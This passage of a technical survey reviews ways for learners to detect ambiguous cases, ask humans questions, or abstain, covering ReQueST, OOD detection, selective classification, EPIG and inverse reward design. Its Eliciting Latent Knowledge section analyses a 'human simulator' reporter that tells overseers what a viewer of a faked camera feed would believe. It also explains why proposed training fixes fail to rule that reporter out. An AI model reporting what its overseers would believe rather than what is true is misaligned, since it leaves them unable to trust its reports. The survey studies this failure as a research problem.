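Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried to get the benefits of synthesis without the blurs. Their method, ReQueST, asks people about imagined behaviour before an agent acts. They illustrate it with the trolley problem, in which a train conductor can stay on the current track or switch to another. Suppose that in every training case, one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. "Minimise deaths" and "never actively harm anyone" then lead to the same choices. The two rules lead to different choices when the current track has more people but the other track isn't empty, so ReQueST should construct such a case.

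The method has five steps:

1. A generative model learns from recorded behaviour which starting situations occur and what each action leads to.
2. Four reward models, which differ only in their random seeds, learn from a few labelled demonstrations to classify each step of behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. The system constructs a sequence of behaviour τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how useful the query is, p is its probability under the generative model, and λ sets the weight given to realism.
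4. A person labels each step of the sequence, the reward models train again, and the system constructs new queries until the person is satisfied.
5. An agent then uses the learned rewards to plan its actions.

J has four versions, and the system constructs a separate query for each. The table shows what each version produced in a simple navigation task, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap.

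| Objective | Purpose | Queries in the navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement among the reward models | Find labels likely to change the models | Edges of the goal and the trap |
| Highest predicted reward | Find behaviour that the models wrongly rate as good | At first a corner beyond the goal, later the goal itself |
| Lowest predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe behaviour | Inside the trap |
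| Greatest novelty | Cover behaviour unlike the labelled examples | Corners of the map |

Reddy and colleagues measure disagreement as the average KL divergence of each model's prediction from the ensemble's average prediction. For an equally weighted ensemble, this equals the BALD score, although they list mutual information as an alternative they did not test.

In the navigation task, the agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the test. Questions in the comparison methods could cover only places the agent visited in training, so these methods never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check that synthesis should pass. When they tested the reward models under the original training conditions,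 ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse.

The best balance between realism and usefulness depended on the task. Every point on the navigation map makes a sensible question, so λ could be zero. In Car Racing, a video game, the constructed videos were incomprehensible even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each video from a real situation and restrict how it could continue. The most realistic setting gave the best results there. Disagreement queries were useful for navigation and for a test with handwritten digits, but in Car Racing the queries with the lowest predicted reward mattered most.

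These experiments don't show whether people could have answered the questions, because software simulated the user. In the digit test, the disagreement queries looked like ambiguous but coherent digits. The simulated user was a classifier, so it labeled every one, much as the second network had done for Baum and Lang.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide data for the generative model. Rating 700 clips generated by the model took another ten person-hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good the behaviour was at each moment.

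The resulting agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent learned to eat all three apples, but only after more than 900 falls. In a second arena, an ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples, while the ReQueST agent still collected some.

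The experiment shows that people can rate imagined behaviour if the videos are good enough. It is weaker evidence about ambiguity, because Rahtz and colleagues chose clips at random or for their high or low predicted reward, never for disagreement. They also told the contractors to give higher scores near an apple and negative ones near an edge or a block, so the contractors didn't have to decide what they wanted the agent to do.

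### When people disagree too

Real photographs can also be hard to label. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares eight image classifiers with human labellers on two datasets. CIFAR-10H has small pictures of animals and vehicles, with labels from 51 people. FER+ has pictures of faces, with up to ten people's judgments of the emotion in each. The table counts people as disagreeing if even one chose a different label from the rest.

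| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 10,000 | 3,572 |
| Models unanimous when people agreed | 93% | 81% |
| Models unanimous when people disagreed | 78% | 46% |
| People disagreed when models disagreed | 85% | 88% |

A system that refers an image to a person only when its models disagree would therefore miss 78% of the CIFAR-10H images that divided people. Using the models' confidence instead would not solve the problem, because human disagreement still averaged 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1 for FER+ images with an average confidence above 0.95. The average for all FER+ images was 0.247.

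The 78% probably overstates the problem, because much of the disagreement between people could be accidental. If each of 51 people mislabelled 2% of images by accident, about 64% of images would have at least one dissenting vote, which is the share that Singh and Pakrashi found in CIFAR-10H. Some of the dissent was probably not accidental, because it tended to involve similar classes, such as deer and horses. But when the models were unanimous and people were not, most of the models gave the wrong label for only 8 of 5,044 images. On FER+, they did so for 103 of 1,195 images, so a missed referral matters more when the labels are emotions.

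The last row of the table matters more for a learner that asks questions, because when the models disagreed, people usually did too, so the answer could depend on who was asked. A system that refers such cases to people should collect several answers and allow for disagreement. If half the labellers see fear in a face and half see surprise, treating one person's answer as the intended rule would hide that people haven't settled on one.

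The most useful images for finding out which rule people meant are those on which the models disagree but people agree. There were 255 of these in CIFAR-10H and 186 in FER+. Singh and Pakrashi consider it inefficient to send such images to people, because people find them easy. That is true if the aim is to get help with hard cases, but a learner needs easy answers that eliminate wrong rules. The counts also leave out images on which people voted 50 to 1, which would usually be clear enough.

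### Describing the rules in words

A learner could describe its rules in words instead of asking people about difficult examples. With Grad-CAM's heat maps or ACE's high-scoring images, the person still has to work out what the rule is. If the learner asks "Did you mean tanks or sunny days?", the person can choose between the rules directly, and the answer applies to every photograph, including kinds that nobody has taken.

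Software can already produce such descriptions for some text classifiers. *UNMASK*, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), gives a language model unlabelled training examples and prompts it to propose superficial patterns, each with a description in words and a short piece of code that tests whether a text has it. The system keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of a contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

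This correlation doesn't show that a classifier uses the word, so the system has a language model remove the pattern from a text without changing the relationship that the label describes. If the classifier then gives the associated label a clearly lower probability, it was relying on the pattern. Of ten patterns tested on MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related classifier, on six. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the classifiers using the patterns, which raised accuracy on a test of shortcuts by up to 12.58 percentage points.

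The descriptions that *UNMASK* produces could serve as questions, although it doesn't put them to a person. A user who read "contains the word *never*" would know at once that this was not what "contradiction" meant. But the method might miss a shortcut that correlates completely with a label. Before editing any texts, it checks whether the classifier gets examples wrong when they have the pattern but a different label, and with complete correlation there are no such examples. An optional filter also removes any pattern that covers nearly all the examples of a class, because the pattern may be part of the definition. "Sunny" covers every tank in the army's photographs, so this filter could discard the rule that the user needs to hear about.

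### What is true and what a person would believe

Sometimes people can easily say which rule they mean but can't label the cases that would identify it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. Another part, the *reporter*, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases they understand well enough to label with confidence.

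Two rules fit those labels. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond visibly stolen | no | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows a convincing fake | no | yes | yes |

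The rules disagree only on the third case, so a committee containing both would select it as the question. The person would see a diamond and answer "yes", and the learner would discard the direct translator, which is the rule the person wanted. Asking nine people wouldn't help, because all nine would make the same mistake. Describing the rules doesn't help either, because people already know they want the truth but don't know which rule the reporter has learned.

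One reply is to get better labels from a person who operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the results. The operator knows that the diamond is a fake, so these labels would count against a reporter that predicts the observer's beliefs. But a reporter could predict what a person would conclude after checking every trick that people know. This rule would fit the operator's labels and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands.

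Other AI systems could help people learn more physics. Christiano and colleagues object that the vault's AI may have acquired some of its knowledge much more easily than anyone could explain it. People could also try to adopt the AI's model of the world, but that model might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond.

Another reply is to keep the same labels but make training favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity might do this, because simulating a person seems to require a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to find the diamond in the predictor's calculations. But if the predictor represents the vault as individual atoms, finding the diamond could be more complicated than simulating a person.

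A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. It will succeed only if simulating a person takes enough computation on the training questions, and Christiano and colleagues could not show how to ensure this. A variant that rewards using the predictor's earliest relevant results has a different weakness. If a robber rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether this is true.

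None of these proposals met the report's standard in 2021, though Christiano and colleagues left the penalty on computing time open for further research. Under this standard, they reject a method once they find any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, so a rejected method might still work in practice. They chose it because they feared that methods that work on current systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving no time to develop new ones.

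In Daniels and colleagues' tests on tampered measurements, nobody had to label the disputed cases, because any disagreement between the two rules meant a bad outcome. The vault's owner could similarly reject every plan for which two reporters disagree about the diamond. But this works only if one reporter is the direct translator. If one predicts what a casual observer would believe and the other what an expert would believe, both will report that the diamond is safe after a theft that no expert could detect.

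## How ambiguity detection differs from refusing unusual inputs

When nobody can answer its questions reliably, a learner can still decline to answer. It can decide when to do so with a *novelty filter*, which scores how closely each input resembles the training data and refuses inputs that score too low. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It is easy to confuse with ambiguity detection because both withhold some answers, but an ambiguity detector instead compares the answers of several rules that fit the training data.

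### Unusual inputs and disputed inputs

The table sorts photographs by whether they look unusual and whether the four rules that fit the army's photographs agree about them.

| | Rules agree | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Looks typical | Green tank in sunshine | Green tank under cloud |
| Looks unusual | Pink tank in sunshine | Green tank in a snowstorm |

A novelty filter and an ambiguity detector both answer for the green tank in sunshine and withhold an answer for the tank in a snowstorm. The novelty filter also refuses the pink tank, but the ambiguity detector answers "yes" because the photograph still shows a tank and sunshine, so all four rules agree. This assumes that the trained networks still recognise a pink tank, and if they might not, refusing is safer.

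A novelty filter may accept the green tank under cloud because tanks and clouds both appear in the training set and only the combination is new. The filter could refuse every new combination, but with twenty recorded facts it would refuse nearly every input.

Many filters measure distance using features that the classifier has learned, and a shortcut can distort those distances. Suppose these features place sunny and cloudy photographs 99 units apart, but tanks and empty fields only one unit apart. A photograph of a tank on a cloudy day is then one unit from the photographs of empty fields on cloudy days, so a filter that allows distances of up to five units will accept it.

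Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual filters for unusual inputs measure either how far an input's features lie from those seen in training or how unsure the classifier is about the label, and that neither shows whether the input comes from a different source. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A distance-based filter separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, hardly better than chance, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs.

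The same paper distinguishes *label uncertainty*, about which known label is right, from *OOD uncertainty*, about whether the input belongs with the training data. A novelty filter should not refuse a familiar kind of input just because its label is uncertain, but an ambiguity detector might be right to ask about it, provided the uncertainty comes from a conflict between rules and not from a problem with the input, such as a blurred photograph.

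### When a shortcut makes the unfamiliar look familiar

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested filters on inputs that contain the shortcut but nothing the labels describe. They trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds whose backgrounds matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They set each filter to accept 95% of ordinary bird pictures, then showed it pictures without birds. The table gives the share of these that each filter wrongly accepted.

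| Birds on matching backgrounds in training | Land and water scenes | Other scenes (the iSUN dataset) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 57.4% | 43.9% |

The figures are rough because each averages four runs that often differed by more than ten points. But the land and water scenes were the hardest to detect in every row, and the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird".

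A better filter used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from each class relative to the usual spread of the features. With 70% of birds on matching backgrounds, it accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated images, the easier case, but still accepted 69% of the land and water scenes.

A simplified model shows why a confidence threshold can't catch all such scenes. If both classes are equally common, the classifier gives a scene without a bird the label "waterbird" with probability

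σ(2βz),

where z is the strength of the water cue and 2β is the weight the classifier puts on it. With β = 1, a scene with z = 2.3 gets a probability of 0.99, and a stronger cue brings the probability as close to 1 as one likes.

A classifier should refuse a photo of an empty lake because neither bird label fits it. A waterbird on land does have a correct label, and a learner should ask about it. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial data to show that a biased classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input that contains the shortcut feature, yet unsure about an example from the training classes that doesn't fit the shortcut. A filter based on that classifier's confidence would therefore accept the empty lake and refuse the waterbird on land.

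SPROD first averages the features of each class and labels every training example by the nearest average. It gives the misclassified examples averages of their own, reassigns the examples in each class to the nearest of that class's averages, and recalculates the averages. It then refuses inputs that are far from every average. Across several datasets, its AUC was 4.7% higher on average than the next-best method's. Waterbirds on land could get their own average, and so count as familiar, only if the training set contains some. If bird type and background were completely correlated in training, the first averages might classify every training example correctly, leaving no misclassified examples to form new averages.

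### Animals to classify and animals to refuse

*VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests for both kinds of mistake. A model has to recognise ten mammals and abstain when a person would. The "must-act" images include animals against unexpected backgrounds, such as a zebra on a road. The "must-abstain" images include similar species outside the ten, such as a donkey, which resembles a zebra. A third group contains cropped and corrupted images, each labelled by 134 people. In the first two groups, novelty is a poor guide to when the model should abstain, because it should recognise the out-of-place zebra but abstain on a donkey that may look quite ordinary.

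The benchmark measures the distance between a model's probabilities and people's answers, with "abstain" as an eleventh option. A distance of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The table shows results for DenseNet, an image network, with three ways of deciding when to abstain.

| Basis for abstaining | Incongruous backgrounds | Near-miss species |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the label | 0.258 | 0.819 |
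| Distance from similar training images | 0.448 | 0.615 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.276 | 0.775 |

Abstaining by distance worked better on the near-miss species and worse on the incongruous backgrounds. No method did well in every category, but better features can improve results on both. For a vision transformer that abstained when unsure of the label, pretraining on ImageNet reduced the distance from 0.556 to 0.107 on incongruous backgrounds and from 0.787 to 0.439 on near-miss species. The near-miss photographs came from a larger ImageNet collection, which may explain some of the improvement on them.

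The ensemble result is weak evidence about ambiguity detection, because the ensemble abstained based on the average entropy of its members' predictions, the term in the BALD formula that doesn't measure disagreement. If half the members had confidently answered "zebra" and the other half "camel", this average would have been close to zero.

### Abstaining exactly where the rules disagree

A system can also use disagreement as a reason to refuse. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies classifiers that may decline to answer after training. A *selective classifier* has a rule f, which gives answers, and a selection function g, which determines whether those answers are used. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and its *risk* is the error rate on those inputs.

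To guarantee zero risk, the classifier predicts with any rule f from the version space and refuses every input on which the rules in that space disagree. Like KWIK learning, this method depends on realizability.

No other strategy that guarantees zero risk can answer more inputs. Suppose another strategy answers "no" for a photo of a tank on a cloudy day. The rule "tank" also fits the training data and gives "yes", so the answer is wrong if the army meant "tank". The same argument applies wherever two surviving rules differ. El-Yaniv and Wiener distinguish refusing when surviving rules differ from the common practice of refusing when a classifier's confidence is low.

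For a finite set of hypotheses F and m randomly drawn training examples, the coverage is at least

1 − (1/m)(ln 2 · min{|F|, |X|} + ln(1/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With sixteen rules, four kinds of photograph and 100 examples, the classifier answers at least 94% of inputs, with 95% confidence. But this applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data. If all four kinds are equally common in the target data, a classifier trained on the army's original photographs refuses half of them, however large m is. The zero-risk guarantee does carry over to the target data, since the intended rule still agrees with every answer the classifier gives.

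Coverage, the share of inputs a classifier answers, can also be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe inputs that lie on two arcs bulging towards each other, with a straight boundary between the classes. However many examples the classifier has, each new point is on the wrong side of some straight boundary that fits them. A classifier that answers only when all the fitting boundaries agree therefore has to refuse every new point.

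Their results are better when the inputs follow a mixture of bell curves, where coverage grows with the amount of training data. For straight boundaries, an efficient test avoids listing all the rules. The classifier adds the new input to the training data, first labelled "yes" and then labelled "no". If a straight boundary can separate the classes in both cases, the surviving rules disagree about the input, and the classifier refuses to label it.

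CAL, the active learner described earlier, asks for a label in exactly the same cases. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) connects the two problems through the size of the smallest subset of the labelled data that leaves the same version space. Two of the army's photographs, one of each kind, leave the same version space as a million. If all four kinds appear, the smallest subset has four photographs, and CAL requests four labels. In general, CAL requests at least as many labels as there are examples in the smallest subset and, apart from logarithmic factors, not many more.

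### What happens after a refusal

A selective classifier's version space stays the same after training, so it refuses every photograph of a cloudy tank for the same reason. If 5% of 100,000 photographs show cloudy tanks, it refuses all 5,000. CAL requests a label for one, discards the rules that the label contradicts and, if the label is correct, classifies the other 4,999.

A person could label the refused photographs and retrain the system, which would turn refusals into queries. But with a novelty filter, many of the labels might not rule out any of the rules. For example, all four rules already predict "yes" for a pink tank in sunshine, so that label wouldn't help choose between them.

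Refusing is better than asking when nobody is available to answer or when a person's answer would be wrong. In the vault example, a wrong answer eliminates the direct translator for every later case, whereas a refusal leaves only that case undecided and keeps both rules. Refusing is also better when no available label is right, such as when a person is asked whether an aeroplane is a cat or a dog.

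A novelty filter can also help when the intended rule is missing from the set. If the army wants an alarm only for hostile tanks but every surviving rule also gives "yes" for friendly ones, neither an ambiguity detector nor a selective classifier abstains. But if friendly tanks have markings that never appeared in training, a filter applied to the whole image may flag them. The filter has to use features that the rules don't use, and it won't help if the markings are too small to make the photograph look unusual.

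*Agnostic Selective Classification*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, drops the assumption that some available rule is perfect. Its classifier is meant only to match the best available rule on the inputs it answers. Like low regret, this doesn't help with friendly tanks if the best rule is "tank".

### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues treat *conservative concepts* as a separate problem from ambiguity identification. A conservative concept leaves out strange and borderline examples, which matters most when a system makes things instead of labelling them. In their example, a system sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept that fits the examples might include tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make but not what anyone wanted.

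An error that a classifier rarely makes can become common when a system uses the classifier to choose designs. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 randomly drawn designs. If those designs are the cheapest, a system that searches a million designs for the cheapest one the classifier accepts will almost certainly choose one of them.

A concept can also be too narrow. If only the 10,000 scanned examples count as screwdrivers, the system may be unable to make any, because it can't copy one as precisely as the scan requires. Training a second model to tell the system's products from real screwdrivers has a similar weakness, because the second model can always recognise the products if the system lacks the exact shades of paint on the originals.

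Taylor and colleagues suggest that a solution to ambiguity identification could help here, by defining the concept as its unambiguously positive instances. The system would then make only objects that are screwdrivers under every plausible rule. It wouldn't need to ask about the others, because one acceptable design is enough. A tank detector can't avoid ambiguous cases this way, because it doesn't choose which photographs it receives.

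If none of the rules depends on size, requiring them to agree wouldn't exclude the tiny screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues therefore also see a role for anomaly detection, which could reject the design because it is far smaller than any example. A system that used both tests would produce only designs that look typical and satisfy all its rules. It is harder to decide how typical a design must be, and Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether "conservative concepts" form a natural category.

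## Which disagreements are worth a question

A learner that asks whenever its rules disagree must limit which rules it considers, because an unrestricted set of rules disagrees about every new input. The breeze example showed this by counting, but it holds in general. For any input x that the labelled data don't cover, each function that fits the data can be paired with one that gives the opposite answer for x and the same answer for every other input. That second function also fits the data, so exactly half of the functions that fit give "yes" for x and half give "no".

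More labels don't change this. The two rules in a pair agree about every input except x, so a label on any other input keeps both or removes both, and the split at x stays even until someone labels x itself. An ambiguity detector with such a set of rules would withhold an answer for every input it had not seen. If colour were recorded, it would refuse to classify a pink tank in sunshine as readily as a green tank under cloud. To avoid this, the learner has to give some rules more weight than others.

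### Counting simple rules for more

The usual way to favour simple rules is to halve a rule's weight for every extra bit in its description. This works well against rules with arbitrary exceptions. If twenty facts are recorded about each photograph, a rule that matches "tank" on all but one kind of photograph needs about twenty extra bits to name that kind. It then gets about a millionth of the weight of "tank", so it hardly matters where it disagrees with "tank".

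But the penalty on complex rules does not remove the question about the breeze, because "windy" is as short as "sunny". It can also suppress the intended rule, as it did with "tank" in the committee that favoured simple rules.

Which rule is simpler also depends on the language used to state it. Suppose we call a photograph "matching" if it shows a tank in sunshine or an empty field under cloud. If the basic words are "sunny" and "matching", the rule "tank" becomes "sunny if matching, otherwise not sunny", which is longer than "sunny". If the basic words are "tank" and "matching", "sunny" is the longer rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this kind of difficulty, and *The New Riddle of Induction*, an online essay about his argument, explains that predictions can depend on seemingly arbitrary choices of basic terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem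 of Induction*, there is no agreed set of rules for sound induction and no serious prospect of one.

A designer can instead build uncertainty into the classifier. Taylor and colleagues describe a Bayesian classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter to the label. Such a classifier would automatically be uncertain about a tank under cloudy skies. They add that this approach depends on having the right variables, which is hard in practice.

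### Wind, elevation and brains

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes how a system with badly chosen weights might behave. Given outcomes that people have rated, the system looks for dimensions on which the ratings give no information and asks about them. It spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things need brains, the programmers have lost interest. The ratings do leave all these questions open, but the system asks the important one too late.

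Soares hoped there might be a "compact criterion" for identifying ambiguities, but he did not propose one. A year later, Taylor and colleagues still called for research into when Bayesian classifiers would identify the important ambiguities.

His other suggestion was to study how people learn concepts from a few examples, as the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues had done. On their account, a child who hears three different horses called "horse" doesn't take the word to mean "animal", because if it did, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were horses. The child also ignores the meaning "all horses except Clydesdales", because words rarely name such categories. Similar expectations could make a learner ignore the breeze.

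Reasoning from coincidence is riskier. The tanks in the army's pictures were all in sunshine because the army photographed them on one day. If half of all tanks stand under cloud, twenty randomly chosen tanks would all be in sunshine only about once in a million times, so a learner that treated the pictures as a random sample of what the army meant would strongly favour "tank and sunny" over "tank". To avoid this mistake, the learner would need information about how people had collected its examples.

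### What an answer is worth

A more general test, from decision theory, is that the learner should ask only if the answer is likely to improve what it does. Suppose a garden robot learned its owner's wishes on a lawn without flower beds. Two rules fit its training data, "be quick" with a weight of 0.9 and "spare the flowers" with a weight of 0.1. The robot then reaches a flower bed that it could cross to save time. Going around the bed has a value of 0 under either rule.

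| Crossing under "be quick" | Crossing under "spare the flowers" | Best choice without asking | Average result without asking | Average result with the answer | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −100 | go round | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | cross | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| +1 | +0.5 | cross | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the top row, crossing without asking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 on average, so the robot should go round. If it knew the answer, it would cross 90% of the time and gain 0.9 on average. It should therefore ask if asking lowers its reward by less than 0.9. In the bottom row, the rules give crossing different values, but the same action is best under each, so knowing the answer would not increase the reward.

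In general, if U(a, h) is the value of action a under rule h, a reliable answer is worth

E_h[max_a U(a, h)] − max_a E_h[U(a, h)],

where E_h averages over the rules by their weights. BALD would give the question "Which rule did you mean?" the same score of 0.47 bits in all three rows, because it ignores the consequences.

Higher stakes make the answer more valuable only up to a point. If crossing would do damage D under "spare the flowers", the answer is worth 0.1D until D reaches 9, and 0.9 from then on. Above 9, the robot would go round if it didn't ask, so asking can only save it time. The value is capped because the robot has a harmless alternative. A tank detector may not have one, since failing to report a real tank can be disastrous.

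An unreliable answer can be worthless even when the stakes are high. If the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, a robot that crossed whenever it heard "be quick" would average 0.81 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.19. That is worse than always going round, so the robot has no reason to ask. With these numbers, the question is worth asking only if the owner errs less than about 8% of the time.

The same test would rank Soares's questions better. Suppose a plan is worth +1 if the doubtful feature doesn't matter. If wind matters, which has a probability of 0.001, the plan is worth −1. If brains matter, which has a probability of 0.5, it is worth −100. The answer about wind is then worth 0.001 and the answer about brains 0.5. But the system would already need roughly the right probabilities and stakes to apply the test, so the test is not yet the compact criterion that Soares wanted.

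### Large differences and small ones

The full calculation requires the value of every action under every rule, so practical methods use substitutes, such as the size of the disagreement. Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, study tasks whose answers have many parts, such as sorting animals into groups. The learner shows the user how it would sort ten animals, and the user confirms or corrects part of the result.

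Under ordinary query by committee, the learner would ask whenever two randomly drawn groupings differed at all. They are likely to differ in some minor detail even when few plausible groupings remain, so the learner would ask far too often. Under structural query by committee, the learner asks with a probability equal to the share of parts on which the groupings differ. For a grouping of ten animals, the parts are the 45 pairs of animals, each of which is either together or apart. If the groupings disagree about two pairs, the learner asks 4% of the time, and if they disagree about twenty, it asks 44% of the time.

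The method also tolerates wrong answers from the user. Each answer multiplies the weight of every grouping that contradicts it by e^(−β), where the constant β sets the size of the penalty. For a finite set of groupings, Dasgupta and Tosh prove that the weight of the intended one approaches 1 if it starts above zero and β is small enough. The proof also assumes that the user gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and sometimes corrects a mistake when there is one.

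In a test on measurements of iris flowers, the method found the intended grouping even though the prior made it much less probable than the groupings found without feedback. This is encouraging for cases like "tank", where the learner's prior favours the wrong rule. On MNIST digits, 1,250 chosen labels gave the same error as 2,500 random ones, but each question had only one part, so the experiment doesn't show whether counting disputed parts helps.

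The largest disagreements are not always the most important. Structural query by committee counts every part equally, so a disagreement about whether people need brains could count for no more than one about where they stand.

### Information about the predictions that matter

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose measuring what a label would reveal about the predictions the model will have to make. Their score, *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), is

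EPIG(x) = E_x*[I(y; y* | x, x*)],

where x is the input the learner might ask about, y is its label, x* is a randomly drawn target input and y* is that input's label. I is mutual information, so the score is high when knowing y would make many target labels easier to predict.

Suppose the four tank rules have equal weight, and the target data contain 10% cloudy tanks and 0.1% sunny empty fields. BALD scores a question about either kind at one bit. EPIG scores the cloudy tank at 0.1 bits and the sunny empty field at 0.001 bits, because each answer helps only with photographs of its own kind. With twenty recorded facts and no restriction on the rules, BALD would still give every unseen kind one bit. If all kinds were equally common, EPIG would give each about a millionth of a bit, which is correct because no single question would help much.

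Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example with a model of smooth curves. The learner needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but it asks about the points M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the BALD score of these questions goes to infinity, while the information they give about those predictions goes to zero.

The same problem appeared in an experiment with 100,000 unlabelled points in a plane. BALD tended to choose points at the extremes and did much worse than random selection, while EPIG did well. Another test involved telling handwritten 1s from 7s when the unlabelled images included all ten digits. EPIG clearly beat BALD, even when it used the unlabelled images as its sample of target inputs. EPIG also beat or matched BALD on three datasets, of telescope readings, satellite images and speech. EPIG can take more computation, because the learner has to compare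 each candidate question with many target inputs.

The idea behind EPIG is older than its name, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to work by David MacKay in 1992. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts it to pretrained models that make predictions from a table of labelled examples. Its score for a target input is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the prediction there. Even if an answer does change the prediction, it has no decision value when the best action stays the same. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG also ignores what a label would reveal about the model's hyperparameters, the settings that determine which functions it considers likely.

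EPIG also depends on a sample of target inputs, which can leave out situations that the system itself will create. Smiling animatronic figures are rare today, so a question about them would score close to zero if the sample came from today's scenes. They would become common only after the system started building them.

### Caution over several reward functions

A system can also use its uncertainty about values to choose safer actions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w* stands for the intended reward and w̃ for the written one,

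P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · R),

where R is the average intended reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β here measures how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes a test in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt to grass. The training map had no lava, so any reward or penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. On the test map, 5% of the squares were lava. The robot sampled plausible reward functions and chose the path with the best worst-case score. It avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally could drive through it.

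A second version resembles the tank problem. Two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training, but in the test, one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and worked from 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the written reward used those numbers directly, but did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier.

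Averaging the reward functions would not produce this caution because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising the average is the same as following one reward function, the mean. ACE's prudent policy maximises the average in CoinRun.

Worst-case planning also has drawbacks. The garden robot would go round the flower bed even if crossing it was worth 0.8 on average and −1 at worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key, but left this to future work. Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward.

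The worst case depends on where each reward function sets its zero point, as does the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured rewards relative to a reference point. Average behaviour in training was the best reference point in their tests, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists comparison with a baseline as one way to compute a cautious policy.

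### Costs that depend on the values in doubt

The main objection to weighing questions by their consequences is that the learner may have to judge those consequences by the same values it is unsure about. This is less serious for a tank detector, because the army can say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one tank. But the garden robot has never seen a flower bed, so it can't tell from its training whether crossing one is worth −100 or −1 under "spare the flowers". If the penalty for asking is 0.5, the robot should ask if crossing is worth −100, but not if it is worth −1.

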